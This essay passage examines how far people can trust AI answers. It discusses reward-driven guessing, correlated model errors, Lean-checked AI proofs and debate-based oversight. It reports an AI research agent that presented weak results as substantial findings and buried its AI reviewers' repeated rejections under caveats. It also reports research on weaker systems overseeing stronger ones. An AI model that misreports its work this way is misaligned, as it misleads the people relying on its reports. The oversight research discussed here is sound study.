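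Vafa and colleagues also argue that a better model, whatever its age, can serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will ask it only for arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If that user asks about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

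People use how hard a task is for humans to predict how well an AI system will do on it, even when this doesn't work. In laboratory experiments reported in Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's accuracy on a set of mathematics tasks had no correlation with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its performance, and seeing many of its results did not stop them.

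More recent measurements suggest that how hard people find a question is only a weak guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam and compared the results with the share of students who had missed each question. The students' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across questions when the models answered immediately, and 18% when the models could reason at length first. The drop may be partly because some models got nearly everything right when they could reason first, which left less variation to explain.

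The researchers also compared how much the extra reasoning helped on easy and hard questions. For each group, they measured how far reasoning reduced the share of questions on which a model did worse than the students. They then subtracted the reduction for easy questions from the reduction for hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3 percentage points, so reasoning helped it much more with questions students had found hard. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, scored −4.0 despite comparable overall accuracy. A user who knew only the two models' exam marks could not tell that they differed in this way.

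Reasoning can also lead a model to get an easy question wrong. On 11 of 204 easier questions, Qwen3-VL-32B was usually right when it answered immediately and usually wrong when it reasoned first. Park and colleagues found that models sometimes replaced a textbook method with more advanced ones.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found somewhat more agreement between models and people. When programmers and AI models tried to understand deliberately confusing code, models trained to reason tended to fail on the same tasks as the programmers, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30, but other models did not. So a user who expects a reasoning model to struggle where people do will be right only slightly more often than chance.

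She also can't tell from the length of an AI system's reasoning whether it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as models reason for longer, the length of their reasoning increasingly reflects how hard people find a problem and becomes a poorer sign of whether the model itself will fail.

Human experts are uneven too, like the garage that was good with starting problems and bad with strange noises. But people have long experience of which human abilities go together. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this experience misleads us about AI, because models lack some of the abilities that underlie human performance, such as monitoring and correcting one's own work. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and points out that a model that is very good on average can still be hard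 to use if nobody can tell where the holes are. He cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

### What training rewards

The way developers train language models gives a more specific reason to expect a gap between checked and unchecked answers. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a vast amount of text. In post-training, it often practises on questions, and the developer adjusts it to make answers that earn high marks more likely.

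During training, a computer can check some of an AI system's answers by comparing a sum with the known result, running a program against tests, or verifying a formal proof. Training on these questions rewards correct answers, or at least answers that pass the check. But a computer can't check a summary of a legal dispute or advice about a difficult colleague in this way, so a person or another AI model has to judge it. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), developers have extended this kind of training to such subjects by giving the judging models rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The training then rewards whatever answers the judge approves, so it favours true answers only as far as the judge can recognise them.

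Suppose a model can answer obscure historical questions in two styles. Its cautious answers are right 70% of the time, and its confident answers, which include more detail, are right 60% of the time. A judge who could look everything up would prefer the cautious style, but one who can't might approve 65% of the cautious answers and 80% of the confident ones, regardless of whether they are true. Training on the second judge's marks would push the model towards the confident style, raising its approval rate from 65% to 80% while lowering its accuracy from 70% to 60%.

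The model could meanwhile keep a perfect record in arithmetic. It would then be like the garage that did honest work only where the driver could see it, even if nobody at the developer intended to deceive anyone. This is the main reason not to apply an AI system's record on gradable questions directly to questions that cannot be graded.

### Do gains carry over?

This would matter less if getting better at gradable tasks also made a model better at everything else. In support of this, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart raises these figures, because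 newer models beat much older ones at almost everything.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why AI models improve at many different tasks together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them together only because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. One general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and a weaker second factor mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Relative to their general level, the Claude models were better at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight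 evidence for the contingent world.

These correlations have two limitations for someone deciding whether to believe an answer she can't check. They compare models with one another, so a model that ranks first in both law and chemistry could still be right 95% of the time in one and 60% in the other. Benchmarks also include only tasks that somebody can mark, so even a perfect correlation among them would not show that the ability extends to tasks that nobody can mark.

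One way to find out is to have people review work that has passed an automatic check. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried this in 2025 with 18 real programming tasks. The AI agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but human reviewers judged that none of that code was ready to use without further work. The tests checked whether the code worked, while the reviewers also considered whether other programmers could understand and maintain it.

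Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose a task that no automatic test could grade. They gave the central questions of two unreleased research papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the results.

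The agent did all of the engineering without human help, but both reviewers rejected its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. It also used less than half of its budget. When the researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent failed in much the same ways.

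The agent had also sent its drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, they never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But the agent mostly responded by adding caveats, and someone who read only its final paper would not have known how consistently the AI reviewers had rejected it.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the papers were clearly poor anyway. Two papers are also a very small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is what one would expect if training had improved the parts of research that can be graded faster than the judgement needed to plan it.

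Some evidence on the other side comes from peer review. In 2025, a major language-technology conference accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi, which had some human help in preparing the manuscript, and a smaller workshop accepted a paper by a fully automated system. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

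### Why models guess

A good record can also mislead when a model tends to guess rather than say it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace them partly to pretraining. They treat any language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that, apart from correction terms that are often small,

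rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting valid statements from invalid ones

This holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will invent at least 20% of the birthdays it states.

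Someone who tests a model on facts about famous people before trusting it would learn very little about its accuracy on facts that only one obscure document records, even if it answered a hundred questions correctly. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many people have written about it, and for the same reason a user already knows the date or can easily look it up. She is more likely to need a model's help with the obscure facts.

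Pretraining doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But according to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine gave none and the other gave only partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and would be right one time in five if they guessed on the rest. The first declines to answer the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses and scores 76, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard, but 24 of its answers are false. A user can rely on every answer the first model gives, while only 76% of the second model's answers are correct.

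Kalai and colleagues propose including in each question the confidence a model needs before answering. With a threshold of *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 90% sure, its expected score for answering is 0 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), and if it is 60% sure, its expected score is −3. Under these rules, the model that guessed would have scored −140, with 76 correct answers and 24 wrong ones (76 − 24 × 9).

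Even a model that guesses could be useful if it attached a well-calibrated confidence level to each answer, so that answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, but noticeably less so afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which several families of models predicted whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. All overestimated their success rates, though newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The researchers tested models only without extended reasoning, because a reasoning model might have solved the task before making its prediction.

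If a user knows that the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, she can read "90%" as "75%". But someone has to check answers to work out that correction, and the right correction may be quite different in subjects where nobody can check them.

### Asking a second model

A user who doubts one model's answer can put the same question to another, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

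Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Some of this agreement may come from flaws in the test. A badly worded question can lead any careful reader to the same wrong option, and when strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is sometimes wrong.

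Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 such questions correctly. The table shows how the value of their agreement changes across four ways their mistakes could be related. In the third row, the second model misses 60% of the questions that the first one misses. That figure is invented, but the 60% agreement on wrong answers is the average that Kim and colleagues found.

| How the models' mistakes are related | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
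|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 640 | 13 | 98% |
| Unrelated questions, but the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 640 | 24 | 96% |
| Often the same questions, and the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 720 | 72 | 91% |
| Identical | 800 | 200 | 80% |

One model's answer alone is 80% likely to be right. Agreement from a second model with unrelated errors would cut the chance of a mistake from 20% to 2%, but agreement from the model in the third row cuts it only to 9%. Disagreement is more useful. The two models in the third row give different answers to 208 questions, and the first model is right on only 80 (38%) of them.

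Correlated errors also matter when one model judges another's answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A developer who trains one model on another's marks therefore risks rewarding mistakes that both models make.

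On some questions, models agree with one another more than with the facts. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of how difficult exam questions would be for students with the students' actual results. The estimates were closer to one another than to the results, and the models tended to underestimate the difficulty. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulties, lower than the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. A teacher who consulted five models might mistake a shared bias for confirmation.

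### How people react to machine errors

Psychologists first worried that people would trust machines too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people became reluctant to use a statistical forecasting method after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also describes a series of studies from 2019, two of them with more than 56,000 people, which found that consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks that seemed subjective or uniquely human, even where algorithms often did better.

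Recent work has also found plenty of over-reliance. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 result in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated how well AI agents would do compared with themselves. They also expected an agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, and still did after seeing evidence against it.

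These findings are compatible because algorithm aversion depends on people noticing errors. People eventually see whether a forecast was right, but a false statement about an obscure medieval treaty looks just like a true one. If people lose trust only when they catch a mistake, they will trust AI systems most on the subjects they are least able to check.

The way models write makes this worse. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared three models' confidence, measured by the probabilities they assigned to their answers, with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence,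 the gap narrowed substantially and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So models often have useful information about their own uncertainty that their usual wording doesn't convey.

In a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice, Dreyfuss and Raux found that potential users also reacted to how humanlike its errors were. Judging a human adviser this way is reasonable, because a strange answer to an easy question suggests general incompetence. But an AI system's strange mistake may be a narrow fault, while a natural-looking one may be the kind of guess it makes all the time.

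### What a user can check

Suppose an AI system writes a briefing with 200 factual claims, and its reader has time to check 30. She should choose them with a random-number generator. If 20 of the 200 claims are false, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one. If she finds none, she can be fairly sure that no more than about 17 are false, though 17 errors would still be a lot for a briefing.

She can use a random sample to estimate how accurate the briefing is as a whole, but any particular claim has only a 15% chance of being included. If her decision depends on three of the claims, she should check those three too, regardless of the sample's results. She should keep the two sets of results separate, because the important claims may be unusually easy or hard to get right.

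The check also has to suit the claim. A reference can be genuine and still not support the sentence that cites it, so she needs to read the passage. She needs to recalculate figures from the original data. For an obscure fact, she could ask the model the same question several times in separate conversations. Different answers would suggest it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did about Kalai's birthday. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time. A parish register or a court file is better confirmation than a second model, which may have learned the same error from the same websites.

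If the briefing covers several subjects, she should sample each separately, since an average could hide a subject that the model handles badly. For claims she can't check, she can look at the most similar claims that someone can check, preferably ones where success depends on the same kind of judgement. An expert can use the method of Kirgis and colleagues and give the system a question she has already answered without publishing the answer. If the system answers poorly, she has good reason not to rely on it for the next question of that kind.

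## Can a claim be made checkable without trusting whoever makes it?

A source's record matters much less when the source also provides a way for others to check its answer. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. According to a well-known story, he silently worked out its value on a blackboard, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same result and sat down to applause. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone in the room could check the multiplication in less than an hour.

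Cole's factors are a certificate, meaning extra material given with a claim that lets others verify it without trusting the source. His audience did not need to know how he had found the factors or whether he was honest, because wrong factors would have given the wrong product. Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that the number is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors, so anyone who doubted him had to understand the method and repeat a long calculation.

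### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but only for readers who can follow it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check them all, which took more than a thousand hours.

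The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". A mathematician can read through a traditional proof from beginning to end, but nobody could do that with this one. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as in an experimental science. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admired a genius called Simon that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought appeals to a computer had a similar form, although people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

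Proof assistants answer much of this objection. These programs check proofs written in a formal language, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in one of them, Coq, in 2005. The AI companies have mostly used another, Lean. Any person or AI system can write a Lean proof, by any method, and a small program called the kernel then checks it. The kernel is a few thousand lines long, and other programmers can write their own versions to see whether they agree. Readers also need to check that the author has not added convenient axioms or used "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. Both show up when Lean lists the axioms that a theorem depends on.

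Someone who relies on a Lean proof still trusts a machine, as Tymoczko said, but a much simpler one than the AI system that wrote the proof. She also has to trust that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd equals seven.

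A short statement is easier to check than a long one, however long its proof is. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the AI system Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean. If each of three checkers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof, and their faults were unrelated, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a billion.

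### What the Navier–Stokes certificate covers

OpenAI had announced its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million Millennium Prize for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, took about 88 hours to find a case in which the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. A less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours on a Lean version of the proof.

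The theorem has very strong support. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run that check without taking the company's word. However, the theorem is about a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force, which the prize's official wording allows, so it doesn't settle whether a fluid with no outside force could break down in the same way.

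OpenAI also published a 166-page paper and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the computer had not checked the paper's argument. They begin with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a bad proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on the claim that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this formula gives −1, while the true value is 1. When they asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean check succeeded even though the original proof was wrong.

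An AI system that formalises a proof from a paper keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem but does not check how closely it follows the paper. If the paper's argument contains an error, the system has to find a different argument to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in the Navier–Stokes code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function obtained from another function, F, by undoing a kind of differentiation. To bound the first *m* derivatives of the result, the paper requires bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code requires bounds on the first *m* + 5. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies and add up their sizes. In the paper, the contribution of each wave of frequency *n* shrinks like 1/*n*³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near *n*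 grows in proportion to *n*, so the total behaves like the sum of *n* × 1/*n*³ = 1/*n*², which is finite. The Lean code uses a separate lemma whose terms shrink like 1/*n*⁴, which requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

The paper's reasoning at this step looks sound, so the mismatch does not expose an error. The Lean code proves a weaker bound that is still enough for the theorem. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds on the effect of pressure by quite different methods. At one point the paper relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use.

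Bastounis and colleagues used Astra to look for these mismatches and told it they suspected some. That could have led it to report problems that weren't there, but they also compared the texts themselves. They further argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving an ambiguity may require settling an unsolvable question. This result is about the worst possible cases, and a mathematician can still compare one lemma with one piece of code.

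They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, but it matters more to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work, because only the weaker version has a certificate.

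Human understanding of the proof lagged well behind the certificate. Few people could follow the argument in September, and Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians were still working through it two months later. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result simplified his work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A Lean check gives a yes or a no, but mathematicians usually also want to know why a theorem is true, partly so that they can use the idea elsewhere.

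### Did OpenAI see its rivals' work?

OpenAI also made a claim about its own conduct that no Lean proof could support. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were doing towards the Navier–Stokes problem before the pair released it. The two had been working towards the problem for some time and had solved a version of a related one about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that rumours about their work led OpenAI's researchers to start on the prize problems.

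The pair had some grounds for suspicion. Buckmaster has said that they put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and that hardly anyone else he knew was approaching the problem through a smooth outside force. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the two mathematicians accused the company of using their data and ideas. But Buckmaster said publicly in September that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

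OpenAI answers that it set separate groups of agents to work on every version of the problem, with and without an outside force. Its agents first solved the Euler problem without a force, while Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved it with one, and OpenAI says the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It also says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

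A copied proof is as valid as an original one, so the Lean code doesn't help decide between these accounts. The differences between the proofs are some evidence that nobody copied, but a useful hint might leave no trace in the finished proof. OpenAI itself says that hearing somebody had solved a prize problem was enough to make it start. An outside auditor could examine what the agents read and the model's training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work, and such an audit would help answer that much more than any proof would.

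A smaller dispute of this kind arose in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results found by an early version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate. OpenAI's announcement said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The certificates showed that the theorems were true, but readers had to rely on people who knew the field to find out how new the results were.

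### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI has since corrected other manuscripts whose mistakes invalidated their conclusions.

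Three withdrawals do not discredit the other 719 manuscripts. But three in 722 is not a measured error rate, because experts could have read only a small part of the collection in a day. The errors are also not independent, since one wrong sign led to the withdrawal of all three papers.

The formalised results do not show that the rest are reliable, because a false result could never have passed the Lean check. Suppose 95 of every 100 results are true. If 42 of the 100 have valid Lean proofs, all five false ones must be among the other 58, so readers should be about 91% confident in each of those (53 ÷ 58).

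Readers would learn more from the failed attempts at formalisation. If OpenAI reported finding a serious error in one of every forty proofs it tried to formalise, readers could expect a similar rate among the proofs it had not yet tried, provided it had not started with the easiest.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands, to help readers judge the successes. If a model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve, and the company publishes every convincing proof, about ten of the published results would be false with 1,000 such problems, and about a hundred with 10,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes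 about AI, had noticed the same gap in August, when OpenAI said that each of its ten solutions had cost about $2,000 but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

Cole spent years on something that others could check in minutes, but the results without Lean proofs can take longer to check than to produce. Infobae reports OpenAI's estimate that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, while an expert might need weeks to check one. Some experts may not bother to check them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these papers, he would probably have deleted them.

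### Yang–Mills: is it the right theorem?

The next large claim came with nothing outsiders could check. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles. Another Millennium Prize problem asks mathematicians to show that the theory exists, meaning that its equations define something consistent, and that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed only the first part. It had a 1,147-page proof and a Lean version, but Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left their release to an outside committee of five physicists, who wanted to satisfy themselves that the proof was correct before they published it.

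Many mathematicians disliked the arrangement. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that a group formed to advise OpenAI on releasing its results called for immediate publication. A computer can check a Lean proof without a committee, so the reason for the delay was unclear.

The committee spent most of its time on the meaning of the theorem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were checking whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. They still held back the 1,147-page version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes their admission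 about it: "we do not claim to fully understand".

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered had been slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. A commenter on Woit's blog had explained that someone might start from the right equations on a grid of points, make the grid finer and finer, and end up with a theory in which the particles do not interact. Lean would accept a proof that this theory exists, because it does, but it would be the wrong theory.

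The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it was based on. Both findings suggest that the committee was not simply approving what it received, even though OpenAI had convened it and one member, Michael Douglas, had already welcomed the 722 manuscripts as the start of a new era.

The proof is no longer secret. The committee released all the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed, and promised to stop delaying releases until physicists had discussed what the policy should be. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* explains that this material also covers theories of quarks and an attempt to unify several forces, and that the assessments of those parts are highly incomplete. Woit objects that OpenAI called the unification attempt a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, though it lacks the Higgs field, an essential part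 of that model.

Even the main result is in dispute. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the prize's official description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties of the result. A weak existence argument shows that a series of approximations must close in on something, but not what that something is like. Similarly, an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 must cluster around at least one value, but this doesn't tell us which. Woit thinks OpenAI has proved only weak existence, and calls its claim to have solved part of the prize problem extremely misleading.

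Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten told Mint that it was a "very important milestone". That is some evidence against Woit, but a milestone need not satisfy the terms of a prize. Nobody in this argument doubts that the Lean proof is valid, but they disagree about whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced.

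### Catching a cheat by asking questions

For some true claims, nobody knows how to write a short proof that others can check. Suppose someone says that two networks, each with 20 points joined by lines, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. If they were the same, she could prove it by giving the relabelling. To prove that they differ, she would seem to have to rule out more than two quintillion relabellings.

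In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can often verify a claim without a certificate by asking questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this method, the interactive proof, in 1985. A year later Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used it to test the claim that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess and will be wrong half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 independent rounds is about one in a million (1 ÷ 2²⁰).

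The blind community used similar arithmetic to test the two people who claimed to see, but had to worry about other ways of cheating. Here the checker made the puzzle herself, so she knows there is no other way to answer. She must keep her choices secret and make a new one each time. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such methods work for a very large class of problems, including deciding whether one player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves.

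A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone show that she holds a certificate without revealing it. In principle, OpenAI could have used one in October to show that it had a valid Lean proof of a published statement while keeping the proof secret. Doing this for a million lines of code would have taken a lot of computing. Physicists would also still have had to decide whether the statement described Yang–Mills theory.

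### AI systems that argue or explain

Interactive proofs require questions with an exact mathematical meaning, and most claims people want to check don't have one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a looser version called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one makes a false claim, the other can point to it, and the judge only has to examine that claim. A reader who checks a random sample of the claims in a long briefing will probably miss a single serious error, but a capable opponent could point it out to her.

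Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could verify part of each argument without trusting the debaters. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debates than with advice from a single AI system.

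These results may not hold as debaters become much more capable than their judges. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how often weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones in four kinds of contest. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91%, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debates. It succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three contests, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code.

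A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and tangled that her opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed having one system break a claim into smaller claims while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win without needing far more computation than its opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in these estimates do not change the final answer much, which may not hold for a long chain of reasoning. Debate also needs an opponent that detects the error, and two models with the same training may both miss it.

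Another approach is to train a model to give answers that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, sometimes with correct solutions to school mathematics problems and sometimes with wrong ones, while the verifier learned to tell them apart. People with little time also became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when it was rewarded for correct ones, but the prover got fewer problems right than a model trained only to be correct. The training also needed problems with known answers.

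In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade written proofs, and added a check on whether the faults the grader reported were real. It then rewarded another model for writing proofs that earned high grades. DeepSeek reported that the system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Research mathematics is harder to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

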